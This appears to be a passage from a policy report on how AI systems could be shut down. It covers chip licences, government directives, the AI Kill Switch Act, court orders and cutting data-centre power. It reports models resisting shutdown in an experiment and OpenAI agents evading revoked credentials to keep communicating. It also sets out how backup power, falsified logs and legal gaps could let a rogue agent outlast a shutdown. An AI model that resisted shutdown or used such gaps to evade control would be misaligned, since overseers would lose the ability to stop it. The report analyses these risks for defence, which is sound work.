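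*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) examines an experiment with a similar result. Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they warned the models that requesting the next problem would run a script that shut them down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of trials.

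An instruction to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the researchers added that this instruction took priority over any other, Grok 4's rate also fell to 2%.

Thorstad accepts that some models resist shutdown in some situations, but he doubts that this tells us much about whether future models would resist when their actions were leading to a catastrophe. The experiment was a single study of one task, nothing in it was dangerous, and most of the resistance came from one model. A team at Google DeepMind also found that three leading models stopped resisting once the instructions told them how to shut down, so the models in the original experiment may have been trying to finish their assigned task.

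A theoretical argument for the larger fear is that almost any goal is easier to achieve if the system keeps running. Thorstad replies that a system may have several goals, including people's welfare, and that a catastrophe would defeat many of them. He adds that some methods of making models accept shutdown reduce their performance, so it matters how strong the evidence is.

Thorstad's criticism of the experiments seems right, but a system doesn't need to value its own survival to be hard to stop. OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test. When the company cleared their message board and revoked their credentials, the agents found new ways to communicate and get online because this helped with the test. For the people trying to stop them, the effect was much the same as if the agents had been resisting shutdown.

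### Chips that need permission to run

Chips with operating licences would stop working unless they regularly received permission to continue, as in Aguirre's idea. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed such licences in 2024.

HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* describes a separate proposal, produced with a University of Cambridge research centre, for how this might work. A small processor attached to the AI chip would hold a cryptographic certificate that the chip can check but only the issuer can create. A regulator would have to renew the certificate periodically, and the chip might disable itself if somebody tampered with it.

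On the shutdown ladder, the system keeps running if the developer does nothing. With licences, the chips would stop unless somebody renewed them, even if the developer was unwilling to act or the system had deceived it. But there would be so many licences that the regulator would probably have to automate renewal, and it would then still need to notice a problem and know which chips to refuse.

The length of the licence also matters. With a 30-day licence, a rogue system could run for up to 30 days after the regulator decided to refuse renewal, or 15 on average if the expiry dates were evenly spread. A one-day licence would stop it within a day, but if the renewal service failed for more than a day, every licensed chip would stop, including those running hospital software.

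According to Axios, CNAS says that versions of the technology already exist but would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. Countries with access to the most advanced chips would also have to coordinate to include the mechanism in all of them. Older chips without it would keep working, and a server or two can be enough to run a capable model. Licences would therefore become useful only gradually, as data centres replaced their equipment.

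The mechanism would also give attackers a new target. An attacker could license any chip by stealing the regulator's signing key, or shut down data centres in many countries at once by disabling the renewal service. A rogue system might try either, and OpenAI's agents were good at finding credentials.

HotHardware also warns that repressive governments could use the mechanism to shut down projects they dislike. A government could do this without a public order by failing to renew a licence and blaming a technical fault. Requiring several independent bodies to approve each refusal would make this harder, but it would slow the response to a real emergency.

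## Who may order an AI system switched off?

In June 2026 the US government sent an AI developer a letter that got two of the world's most capable models withdrawn. No American AI law lets anyone order a running system shut down, so officials used export controls, which exist mainly to limit foreign access to sensitive technology.

### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Filters diverted requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model with some safeguards lifted. Only a small group of security teams and infrastructure companies could use it, under a programme run with the government.

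Anthropic received the Commerce Department's directive at 5:21 pm on 12 June. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from two of the company's models, and this included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

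The government cited national-security powers, but Perez reports that it did not publish the directive or state its exact legal basis. American export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, which may explain why the directive covered Anthropic's staff. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as an escalation in the use of export controls and said developers should consider whether they need to check their users' nationality.

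The government said it acted because someone had demonstrated a way around the safeguards. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models could do much the same, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

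Outsiders can't tell who was right about the danger, because the government disclosed no specific finding. But the order didn't fit its stated purpose well. American criminals could use a bypass as well as foreign ones, so barring foreigners wouldn't have fixed the problem. The withdrawal also took Mythos 5 away from the security teams in the government's own programme.

Officials had loosened the restrictions on Mythos 5 by 26 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the bypass and the government had checked it. This condition was sensible, but no law required it, and officials could have asked for something unrelated to safety. In the same weeks OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 under protest at the government's request, although the government's only leverage was a set of voluntary agreements.

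Aviation shows how such an order can work under a statute. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes but before anyone had established the cause. The order took effect immediately, though planes already in the air could continue to their next planned landing. The FAA lifted it 20 months later, after specifying the corrections each aircraft needed before flying again. Airlines could read the FAA's order and the conditions for ending it, while Anthropic's customers had only the company's account of the order that affected them.

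### Who may stop what, and on what evidence

Perez thinks the phrase "kill switch" hides the difficulty, because a switch is only a device and somebody has to be entitled to use it. He divides the problem into four questions:

- **Technical affordances:** what can anyone actually stop, how quickly, and with what side effects?
- **Interruption authority:** who may order the stop, and against whose objections?
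- **Epistemic triggers:** what evidence is enough to justify it?
- **Epistemic standing:** whose knowledge counts when people disagree?

In June only the first question had a clear answer, since Anthropic could cut off access. The company and the government disagreed about the other three.

Older industries have differed on who may order a shutdown. Under the rules of London's Metropolitan Railway in 1898, everyone likely to be near an obstruction, from drivers to gatekeepers, had to carry detonators, small charges that exploded under a passing wheel. A driver who heard one had to stop and treat the absence of any further signal as a sign of danger. In California's oil refineries today, any employee may recommend a shutdown, but only the qualified operator in charge may order one, because stopping a chemical process abruptly can cause the leak it was meant to prevent.

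Giving many people the authority to stop something works when anyone can see the hazard and stopping is fairly safe. One misbehaving agent on an office computer meets both conditions reasonably well, so the employee sitting in front of it should be able to stop it. But with a model that thousands of companies depend on, few people can see what it is doing, and switching it off would disrupt all of those companies.

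Still, Perez argues that AI law goes too far in the other direction, because it relies almost entirely on knowledge from the companies it regulates. Under the EU's rules, a hospital that finds a dangerous fault in a high-risk system has to suspend its own use and report the fault, but it has no say in whether other hospitals keep using the system.

### What forty laws and policies require

Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI, and found binding stop requirements in seven. Only three of these deal with stopping a system while it is running: the EU's AI Act, Vietnam's AI law, and Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, an older law on digital services. The table sets out their main provisions and the EU's separate power over general-purpose models.

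| Provision | Who may act | When | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: stop button on high-risk systems | The person overseeing the system | Whenever that person decides | No public authority can order its use |
| EU: suspension of high-risk systems | The organisation using the system | It has reason to think the system presents a risk | Other users' systems keep running |
| EU: withdrawal of general-purpose models | The European Commission | Where necessary and appropriate | Takes the model off the market, with no procedure for an emergency stop |
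| Korea: emergency shutdown | The head of any central government agency | To prevent imminent harm to life or body | No agency leads, and companies can refuse for "good cause" |
| Vietnam: suspension or recall | Developers, providers and state agencies | After a serious incident | No conditions for restarting |

The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, including the stop button requirement and the duty to suspend, until at least December 2027. For now, its main tool against a dangerous frontier model is the Commission's power to have it withdrawn.

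The other four binding laws are further from an emergency stop. Two sets of Chinese rules mainly let regulators suspend a service whose provider refuses to correct a violation. A second Korean law lets a minister order a company to end a violation, but only after an investigation. The nearest thing to a stop requirement in American AI law is in California's AI Transparency Act, which requires a developer to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has disabled the system's ability to label its output as AI-made.

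The safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI do not commit the companies to being able to halt a running model. OpenAI is now building tools to do this, but voluntarily. The United Kingdom had no binding AI statute as of July 2026, so a minister who wanted to stop a system there would have needed to use a power written for another purpose. None of the forty texts covers the chips or the power supply, so an order to cut a data centre's electricity would fall under electricity law.

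The count of seven out of forty understates the legal power to stop AI systems. The forty include thirteen very similar American state laws on companion chatbots, and counting those as one would make it seven out of 28. Perez also left out laws that regulate an activity in which AI may be used. In 2023, for example, California took Cruise's driverless taxis off the road by suspending the company's permits, without needing an AI law. Governments can already stop AI in cars and aircraft, but they have much less power over general-purpose models, which don't belong to any particular industry.

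### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez's study of AI incidents shows who has used such powers. It draws on the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex each read a summary and up to eight reports for every incident, without seeing the other's answers. They recorded what had stopped the system, if anything, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Where they disagreed, Perez decided the case himself or applied rules he had set in advance. He resolved the remaining disagreements against his own thesis.

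Nobody stopped the system in roughly 80% of incidents (972 of 1,213). These include some in which the system was withdrawn only after the harm was complete. In 2016, for example, a security robot ran into a small child in a Californian shopping mall and continued its patrol. The mall withdrew its robots within days, which was too late to count as a stop.

Companies and other private organisations made 76 of the 241 stops by withdrawing a system. Government agencies ordered 58, courts ordered 41, and platforms or cloud providers carried out 34. Only 32 came from an automatic cut-off inside the system, the closest thing to a literal kill switch.

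Using language models as coders made it possible to cover the whole database, but the results are rough. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of incidents, but they would often agree by chance because both usually answered "nothing". On a scale that corrects for this, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, they scored 0.46 on what had stopped the system and 0.32 on whether a stop was feasible. The models can also make the same mistake. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which they had agreed and changed five.

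The 80% figure for incidents without a stop is probably about right for this database, since it rises only to 83% among incidents both models coded identically. It is a less reliable guide to AI in general, because a stop that prevents all harm rarely makes the news.

His finding that the missing element was usually legal is much weaker. In 632 incidents, somebody could have had a way to stop the system but didn't. He attributes 506 of these to missing legal authority and 126 to missing technology. But one of his rules told the coders to classify deepfakes and similar content as a legal gap, and Claude cited that rule in 331 of the 506. Without those cases, the split is 175 to 126. Many of the 331 may be legal gaps, but the rule required that classification regardless of the evidence.

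For agentic systems, the missing element was technical in 30 cases and legal in five. These numbers are small, and only six of the 30 technical gaps involved software agents. Most of the others involved vehicles and robots. Still, the numbers fit what happened at OpenAI, which had the right to stop its own agents but needed more than a week to find all the copies. A legal power to order a stop has little effect if the developer hasn't built the means to carry it out.

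### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to stop their own systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order them to do so. The Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. According to Anadolu Agency, it would not give officials a shutdown button or access to developers' servers.

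The bill covers an AI system if it took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, at American cloud prices, and if the company offers it to outside users and earns at least $500 million a year from it. The company would have to be able to refuse new requests, block accounts, reduce the system's computing power, disable individual capabilities and shut the whole system down.

DHS could issue an emergency order if a system did any of the following:

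- sabotaged an instruction to shut down;
- hid its abilities or actions from monitoring, or subverted the monitoring;
- changed its own safety restrictions, or gained access to its own weights, without authorisation;
- pursued a goal its developer never intended;
- ignored instructions in critical infrastructure or another high-stakes setting;
- caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage through unintended conduct.

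Only the last of these requires anyone to have been hurt, so DHS could act on early signs of trouble. It would first have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate, which might mean starting with limits on access or on one capability. The developer would have to preserve the weights and records, tell users where possible, and confirm that it had complied. Officials could check this through audits and on-site inspections.

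A company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, and DHS would have five days to decide. The request would not suspend the order. The company could then take the case to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

Penalties would reach $2 million a day for breaking the general requirements and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. For a system that earns $500 million a year, each day of defiance would cost about fifteen days' revenue. But a system that earns more than $7.3 billion a year would bring in more each day than it was fined.

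Broadband Breakfast reports that the revenue test is based on what the operator earned from the system in the previous year. A new model would have no revenue from that year, so unless DHS treated it as part of an older product, the law might not cover it during its first months, when the least is known about it. Fable 5, for example, had been public for three days when the June directive arrived.

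The bill also doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally, and it wouldn't apply to people who run their own copies of an open model. Perez adds that DHS could give orders only to the company operating the system, not to its cloud provider, and that the bill sets no time limit for an order and no conditions for ending it.

California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, was better in some of these respects. It would have required developers, and in some cases the operators of computing clusters, to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of a model, its training and every derivative the developer controlled. Developers would have had to say in advance when they would carry one out, and consider whether it might disrupt critical infrastructure. But the bill gave no official the power to order a shutdown, and developers wouldn't have had to shut down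 copies of an open model that other people controlled.

By late November the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the newly elected members take office on 3 January 2027. If it doesn't pass by then, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Lieu would be well placed to do that, because House Democrats, who will control the chamber, have elected him to their fourth-highest post. The Republican Brett Guthrie also supports requiring a kill switch, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. States could also require kill switches in the AI systems they buy. In September, Oregon's governor ordered officials to consider doing this for some of the state's systems.

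### Going to court

Courts can order a system stopped without any AI statute. In 2022 a Brazilian court halted facial recognition in the São Paulo metro. In the United States, a claimant can ask for a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the court decides the case. The claimant has to show, among other things, that irreparable harm is likely, and the Supreme Court held in 2008 that a mere possibility isn't enough. An injunction works for a system that is already hurting an identifiable person, but it would be much harder to get one against a model that has a small chance of causing a catastrophe.

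A claimant can sometimes get a court order without knowing who is responsible. In 2011 the English High Court granted an injunction against unidentified people to stop them spreading intimate images from a woman's missing phone. In the same year an American court let the government take over the servers that controlled Coreflood, a network of infected computers, and send the malware a command to stop. Officials might want to do something similar to a rogue agent on other people's machines. But investigators had to find the Coreflood servers first, and an agent with many copies might not have any controlling servers.

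Courts can also order a model deleted. A 2024 order barred the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its shops for five years and required it to delete algorithms built from its customers' images. The company had to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement, because an outsider can't easily check that nobody has kept a copy.

Injunctions are a useful addition to official powers, but they depend on somebody who knows about the harm and can afford to sue. Disputes can also take years. LinkedIn and a company that copied data from its site fought for more than five years over whether LinkedIn could block that company's access.

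### Who could misuse a shutdown power?

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, says in FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch' as AI models display rogue* (2026) that companies, not governments, should control the kill switch. The June directive lends his view some support. But a company loses money when it stops a system, and OpenAI let its test continue after an alert had shown that something was wrong. Under Lieu's bill, the government would decide and the company would carry out the order, so a company that thought an order was unlawful could refuse and risk the fine. The possibility of refusal would be a weak check on officials, but they would face no check at all if they controlled the servers directly.

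A president might want to use a shutdown order to silence a chatbot that criticises him, or to punish a developer that supported his opponents. An official could probably find a pretext, because the phrase "a goal its developer never intended" could describe much ordinary chatbot misbehaviour. The duty to consult two other officials would offer little protection, because the president can dismiss all three. The proportionality requirement would help more, because a court could ask why DHS hadn't tried something milder first.

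The court might rule too late, though. Reconsideration alone could take a week, and a ruling would take longer. The June withdrawal lasted 19 days. An order issued three weeks before an election could have its full effect before any judge reviewed it.

Even winning in court may not get a system restarted. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government stopped deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked the order with an injunction, finding that the government had wrongly assumed every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The government withdrew the order and issued another that did the same thing. An appeals court held that this was not contempt, because the injunction covered only the first order. Drilling rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies went bankrupt.

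Perez would require officials to give reasons for each order, name the activity to be stopped, and state what would allow it to resume. Each order would expire after a short period unless officials showed again that it was necessary. Expiry is probably the most valuable requirement, because the government would have to keep justifying the shutdown while the company waited. Congress could also require a judge's approval to extend an order beyond the first few days. Officials could still act at once in an emergency, but couldn't keep a system off on their own authority.

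Authority can also be too divided. An American workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger can only warn the people there and recommend that the labour secretary go to court. That protects employers from a rash inspector, but it would be far too slow for an agent that is spreading between networks. In Korea, by contrast, any agency head may request a shutdown, but each might wait for another to do it. Letting one named official act alone for a few days before a judge takes over seems better than either system.

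Attackers could misuse the switch too. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match its owner's. A forged government order could exploit the same weakness in a company. The remedy is to verify every order through a system that the agent can't alter and that doesn't rely on the agent's judgement. Under Lieu's bill, each developer would also have its own switch, so one break-in wouldn't stop every model in the country. But any company that can shut down a whole service quickly has a few staff accounts that can do it, and attackers will target those accounts.

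Companies might also do only what the law strictly requires. When an American court made Apple let app developers link to payment pages outside its store, Apple allowed the links but charged a commission on the purchases and added a warning screen that the judge found was designed to put users off. An AI developer could build a switch that works in a demonstration but misses half the copies in a real emergency. Regulators could guard against this with unannounced drills, in which the developer has to stop a real but unimportant system and prove that no copy is still running.

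Drills wouldn't solve the problem of late reports. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, but the attack on Hugging Face was over in five days. From January, New York will give developers 72 hours. Both New York and California require disclosure within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Neither state's law gives the office that receives the report any power to stop the system.

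## Does cutting the grid supply stop a data centre?

A utility can disconnect a data centre from the grid by opening a breaker, but the computers inside will usually keep running on batteries and generators. This backup equipment works the same way whether a storm or a government cuts the power. Anyone who wants to stop the computers also has to shut off the batteries and stop the generators, either directly or by cutting off their fuel.

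### From the substation to the chip

High-voltage lines carry electricity to a large data centre. At a substation on or near the site, transformers reduce the voltage, and a breaker lets the utility cut the connection. Transfer switches connect the building to either the grid or its own generators. The current then passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which usually contains batteries, to the racks of servers. There, smaller units convert it to the low voltage that chips need.

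The utility controls this chain only as far as its own breaker. The equipment beyond it normally belongs to the site's owner or tenants, so the utility can't turn off the site's generators.

UPS designs differ, according to *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid. Some operators install units of 2 to 5 megawatts that each serve many racks, while others put a unit of 3 or 4 kilowatts in every rack. Rotary systems replace the batteries with a heavy flywheel, whose momentum keeps producing electricity for the short time a diesel engine takes to start.

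Hardly anyone in a data centre would notice in the first seconds after its grid supply was cut. Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services writing in a personal capacity, describes the sequence in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*. A switch operates in less than a sixtieth of a second, the batteries take over, a signal starts the generators, and the site keeps computing "without dropping a transaction".

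Over the next few minutes the generators take over from the batteries. NERC explains that operators intend the batteries to carry the load only until the generators are running. The generators also have to power the cooling equipment, because without it the chips would soon overheat and have to stop.

After that, the site can run for as long as it has fuel and the generators keep working.

### How long would a 100-megawatt site last?

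Suppose a data centre draws 100 megawatts, including its cooling, and its batteries can carry that load for five minutes. The batteries would need to hold about 8.3 megawatt-hours (100 × 5/60). If the generators failed to start in that time, the site would lose power.

If the generators start, they have to produce 2,400 megawatt-hours a day (100 megawatts × 24 hours). A litre of diesel contains about 10 kilowatt-hours of energy, and a large generator turns roughly 40% of it into electricity, so each litre yields about 4 kilowatt-hours. The site would burn 25,000 litres an hour, or 600,000 litres a day. Tanks that hold enough for 48 hours would contain 1.2 million litres. After that, the site would need about 20 deliveries a day from 30,000-litre road tankers.

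| Time after disconnection | What powers the computers | What would stop them |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 minutes | Batteries | The generators don't start |
| Up to 48 hours | Generators, using stored diesel | Somebody shuts them down on site, or they break down |
| After 48 hours | Generators, using delivered diesel | The tankers stop coming |

The five-minute and 48-hour figures are assumptions, and real sites vary a lot. The fuel consumption figure is more reliable because it follows from the energy in diesel and the efficiency of the engines.

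Officials could easily stop 20 tankers a day at the gate, but this would have no effect for two days. The operator could also make the 1.2 million litres of fuel last about 20 days by turning off most of the site, cutting its draw from 100 megawatts to 10. The two servers that can hold a trillion-weight model draw less than 29 kilowatts, so a small generator could run them for years on that much fuel.

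Some AI sites may have less backup power than this. A training run can save its progress and resume later, so an owner may decide that a full set of generators isn't worth the cost. In *OpenAI pledges data center power cuts*, Geman (2026) quotes John McCarrick, OpenAI's head of energy policy, on the old rule that data centres must be available 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. McCarrick said a large competitor had been defending that rule a year earlier, but "I don't think anybody's doing that now".

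If McCarrick is right, cutting the grid supply could become more effective at new AI campuses because their owners buy fewer generators. But owners would probably cut backup power first for machines used for training and last for machines that serve paying customers. A rogue agent built on a finished model could easily be running on the machines that serve customers.

### Campuses with their own gas plants

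Some developers build or rent gas-fired power plants on their own sites, often because they can't get a grid connection soon enough. The grid operator can't cut power to a site that has no grid connection, and disconnecting a site that uses both sources removes only part of its supply.

Unlike diesel generators, which run on fuel stored on site, gas plants usually depend on a pipeline. A 100-megawatt plant that turns 40% of the fuel's energy into electricity burns about 24,000 cubic metres of gas an hour, and few sites store that much. If the pipeline company closed the valve, the turbines would stop long before a diesel site had emptied its tanks. The campus would then need another source of power to keep running.

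A campus with its own gas plant can be easier to stop than an ordinary data centre, but only if the order goes to its gas supplier, which is subject to different laws from an electricity utility. An official who had planned to call the utility would have to start again with the gas supplier's lawyers and safety procedures. Stopping a campus with gas turbines, a grid connection and diesel generators would take three separate actions.

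### Two accidental tests in northern Virginia

Northern Virginia has so many data centres that large numbers of them have disconnected at once during faults on its grid.

At about 7 pm on 10 July 2024, a device that protects a 230,000-volt line from lightning failed and caused a short circuit. The line's automatic controls cut the current, then repeatedly switched it back on, as they would after a branch had brushed the wires. Because the damage was permanent, each attempt caused another short circuit. NERC counted six in 82 seconds. Each lasted no more than 66 milliseconds but reduced the local voltage to between 25% and 40% of normal.

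About 1,500 megawatts of demand disappeared from the grid when data centres' own equipment moved them to backup power, although the utility hadn't disconnected any of them.

Most sites stayed on backup power because of a setting that counts disturbances. Typically, if the voltage drops three times within a minute, the equipment switches the site to backup and keeps it there until somebody reconnects it by hand. The third drop came about 16 seconds after the first. Around 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid at that moment and stayed off for hours.

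A larger event followed on 22 July 2026. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C., says a mechanical failure took another 230,000-volt line out of service at 7:56 am. Data centres using 2,970 megawatts switched to backup power. This raised the grid's voltage, and data centres using another 1,099 megawatts disconnected in response. PJM's total demand fell from 99,984 to 96,205 megawatts, a net drop of nearly 3,800.

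Both events are strong evidence that cutting the grid supply doesn't quickly stop a typical data centre, because they involved many sites with different owners and no one had warned the staff. They don't show how many servers failed, because NERC and PJM studied the grid, not the computing. They also don't show how long the sites could have run without the grid, since it was available whenever the owners wanted to reconnect.

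### Why sudden disconnection can endanger the grid

Power plants must produce almost exactly as much electricity as customers are using at each moment. When a large user suddenly disconnects, the surplus makes the generators spin faster, and the frequency of the current rises above its normal 60 cycles a second. The voltage also rises, because less power is flowing through the lines. If either rises too far, it can damage equipment or cause further disconnections.

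The grid coped on both occasions. In 2024 the frequency peaked at 60.047 cycles a second and took about four minutes to settle, while operators lowered the voltage by switching off equipment that normally supports it. In 2026 PJM quickly reduced generation and restored the required balance within nine minutes, inside the 30-minute limit. But the second wave of disconnections in 2026 is worrying because it shows how one group of data centres leaving the grid can cause another group to disconnect.

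Grid operators have traditionally prepared for the sudden loss of a large power plant, not of a comparable amount of demand. Power Magazine reports that NERC counted two data-centre disconnections of more than 1,000 megawatts in 2025 and expects such events to grow as sites get larger and cluster together.

None of this is a good reason to refuse to disconnect a single site. A 100-megawatt data centre draws less than a thirtieth of what PJM lost in July 2026, and even a 1,000-megawatt campus draws about a quarter. In a planned cut, unlike an unexpected fault, utility staff could also reduce generation at the same time. The risk would be greater on a small grid, or if officials didn't know where a rogue system was running and disconnected every data centre in the region.

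NERC warns that if too many sites reconnect at once, their demand can unbalance the grid, just as their disconnection did. A shutdown order should therefore specify how the sites will reconnect, as well as when they must disconnect.

New rules should make data centres less likely to disconnect by accident. In Texas, requirements for them to stay connected through brief faults took effect on 1 August 2026. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates electricity transmission between states, has ordered NERC to submit its first binding standards for large computing sites by 31 December. PJM expects requirements on staying connected to follow in 2027. These rules will protect the grid, but sites will still be able to run on backup power after a deliberate cut.

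The rules could also help with a shutdown by providing information that anyone planning an emergency disconnection would want. A NERC alert in May 2026 asked grid planners to collect details of each site's UPS settings, its protective equipment, and how quickly its demand can fall and return.

### Emergency orders that keep data centres running

The US government already has emergency powers over electricity, and it used them often in 2026. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary order temporary changes to the "generation, delivery, interchange, or transmission of electric energy". The secretary must first find that a sudden rise in demand, a shortage of supply, or "other causes" have created an emergency. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* describes this as broad discretion to require almost any temporary change in how the electricity system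 operates.

The U.S. Department of Energy's *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026) lists several orders from July 2026 that allowed the grid operators PJM and the Southwest Power Pool to call on customers' backup generators as a last resort. The operators could do this just before declaring the most serious level of grid alert, or during it, when they may impose rolling blackouts.

PJM received another such order in October, when warm weather coincided with power plants closing for maintenance. According to Infobae's *EEUU declaró la emergencia eléctrica en 13 estados y Washington D.C* (2026), PJM expected to come within 900 megawatts of its minimum reserve on 14 October. The order covered batteries and generators at data centres, factories and other large sites. It exempted those at hospitals, emergency call centres, air traffic control, defence facilities, water plants and gas pipelines.

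These orders can move a data centre off the grid, but they are meant to keep it running while leaving more electricity for everybody else. E&E News' *DOE allows PJM to curtail data center power to prevent blackouts* quotes PJM's May request to make data centres with backup generators "rely on power generated by those facilities". If an official used the same order against a rogue system, the system would keep running on diesel.

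It isn't clear how often grid operators have used this power. The Congressional Research Service counts seven orders about backup generators in the summer of 2026, but can't tell how much the generators ran in response.

The orders show that the government can act quickly when the legal basis is familiar. PJM applied for one order on 1 September and got it the same day. It applied for the October order on the 11th, and Energy Secretary Chris Wright signed it the next day. The department could probably process a request to disconnect a data centre just as fast if it had the authority to grant one.

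That authority is doubtful. In September 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington struck down an order that had kept a Michigan coal plant open. The court held that the section covers only "a grid-reliability risk that calls for an immediate response" by the department. A rogue system that steals money or hacks hospitals could do great harm without putting the grid at risk.

The government would have a much better case if the system attacked electricity companies. The agent in Colgan and colleagues' example has broken into utilities, so the secretary might argue that it threatens the power supply. A separate section of the Act gives the secretary further powers after the president declares that a cyberattack or similar event is endangering the grid. But under either section, officials would have to persuade a court that cutting off a customer would protect the grid. The Congressional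 Research Service describes orders to run power plants, connect grids, clear vegetation and start backup generators, but none that made a customer stop using electricity.

### Power cuts by law and by agreement in Texas and Georgia

Texas has more direct power over large users. Senate Bill 6, enacted in 2025, applies to sites with a demand of 75 megawatts or more. Those that connect after 2025 must have equipment that lets the utility cut their supply when the grid operator orders blackouts to prevent a wider collapse. Before ordering blackouts, the operator can also tell some large sites with enough backup power to reduce their demand or switch to their own generators.

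Requiring the equipment before the site connects is an important strength of the law, because nobody has to work out during an emergency which breaker to open or how to reach it. But the law only allows cuts during a grid emergency, so it wouldn't allow one to stop a rogue AI system when Texas had plenty of electricity. It also lets the site keep running on backup power. The legislature could make a dangerous AI system grounds for a cut, but the law would have to cover the backup generators too.

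OpenAI has promised something similar without a law requiring it. According to Geman, it has pledged to cut demand at a planned campus in Effingham County, Georgia, by up to 1,000 megawatts when the grid needs relief. That is about as much power as 700,000 homes use. In November 2026 OpenAI announced a programme to make similar commitments at other American campuses that it develops itself. It says it will agree with utilities on how much it will cut at each campus, how quickly and for how long.

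The pledge matters more for a shutdown than its stated purpose suggests, because OpenAI will need a tested way to cut a huge amount of demand when somebody outside the company asks. If it does this by pausing computing, engineers could extend the same controls to stop the whole campus, but if it switches to batteries or generators, the models will keep running. A utility trying to prevent a blackout has no reason to care which method OpenAI uses, and an agreement that measures only the power drawn from the grid doesn't distinguish between them.

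The arrangement also depends on OpenAI's cooperation, but emergency disconnection is mainly for cases in which the developer is unwilling or unable to act. The agreement would be more useful if it gave someone else a way to verify that the chips had stopped.

### Refusing new connections

A government can also limit AI by refusing to connect new data centres to the grid. This can slow the growth of the computing power available to train and run future systems, but it does not affect a system that is already running. A developer can order chips and download software within weeks, but a site that uses as much electricity as a city needs substations, lines and power plants that take years to build.

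Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because of their demand for electricity and land. It began accepting applications again in 2022, under stricter conditions, and now makes developers compete for limited capacity. Ireland restricted new connections around Dublin for several years, then required new data centres to provide their own generating capacity. These policies show that a government can make developers wait or meet conditions before they get power, although neither country was trying to contain AI.

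The Irish condition would make the grid harder to use as a kill switch, because it relieves pressure on the national supply by making each site better able to run without the grid. Refusing a connection for a long time could have the same effect, since the developer may build a gas plant instead. A regulator who wanted to keep control would have to set conditions for private generation too.

In the United States, it isn't settled who may set such conditions. PJM proposed connecting some large users without matching new generation if they agreed to reduce their demand ahead of grid emergencies. On 9 October, FERC rejected the proposal because it would "intrude on state jurisdiction over retail rates" and seemed to discriminate against large users, according to T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers ‘Maximum Gen Alert’*. A Senate bill would explicitly let states require data centres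 to limit their power use at times as a condition of grid service.

FERC approved PJM's proposed registry of users that draw 50 megawatts or more, which will record their location, the source of their capacity, and how quickly their demand will grow. NERC's draft criteria would cover smaller sites, starting at 20 megawatts. Both would help officials find large data centres, but not identify which AI models were running inside.

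### Could anyone lawfully cut the power in time?

Colgan and colleagues conclude that if the United States decided tomorrow to stop an escaped AI system by cutting its electricity, neither federal nor state officials could do so both quickly and lawfully. They identify five ways a shutdown order could fail today, including the difficulty of locating the hardware, backup power at the site, and several uncertainties about the law and about which institutions would have to act.

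An agent's activity on the internet may not reveal which building houses its hardware. In the example from Colgan and colleagues, investigators would have to trace the agent to a shared data centre before they could ask anyone to disconnect it, and they couldn't rely on the firm's logs, which were falsified. A registry of large electricity users would list the building but not the software the tenant runs there.

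Backup power would then keep the agent running for hours or days more. A useful order would therefore also have to require the operator to shut down the generators and batteries. That amounts to an order to close the facility, and cutting the grid supply would only make it harder for the site to restart.

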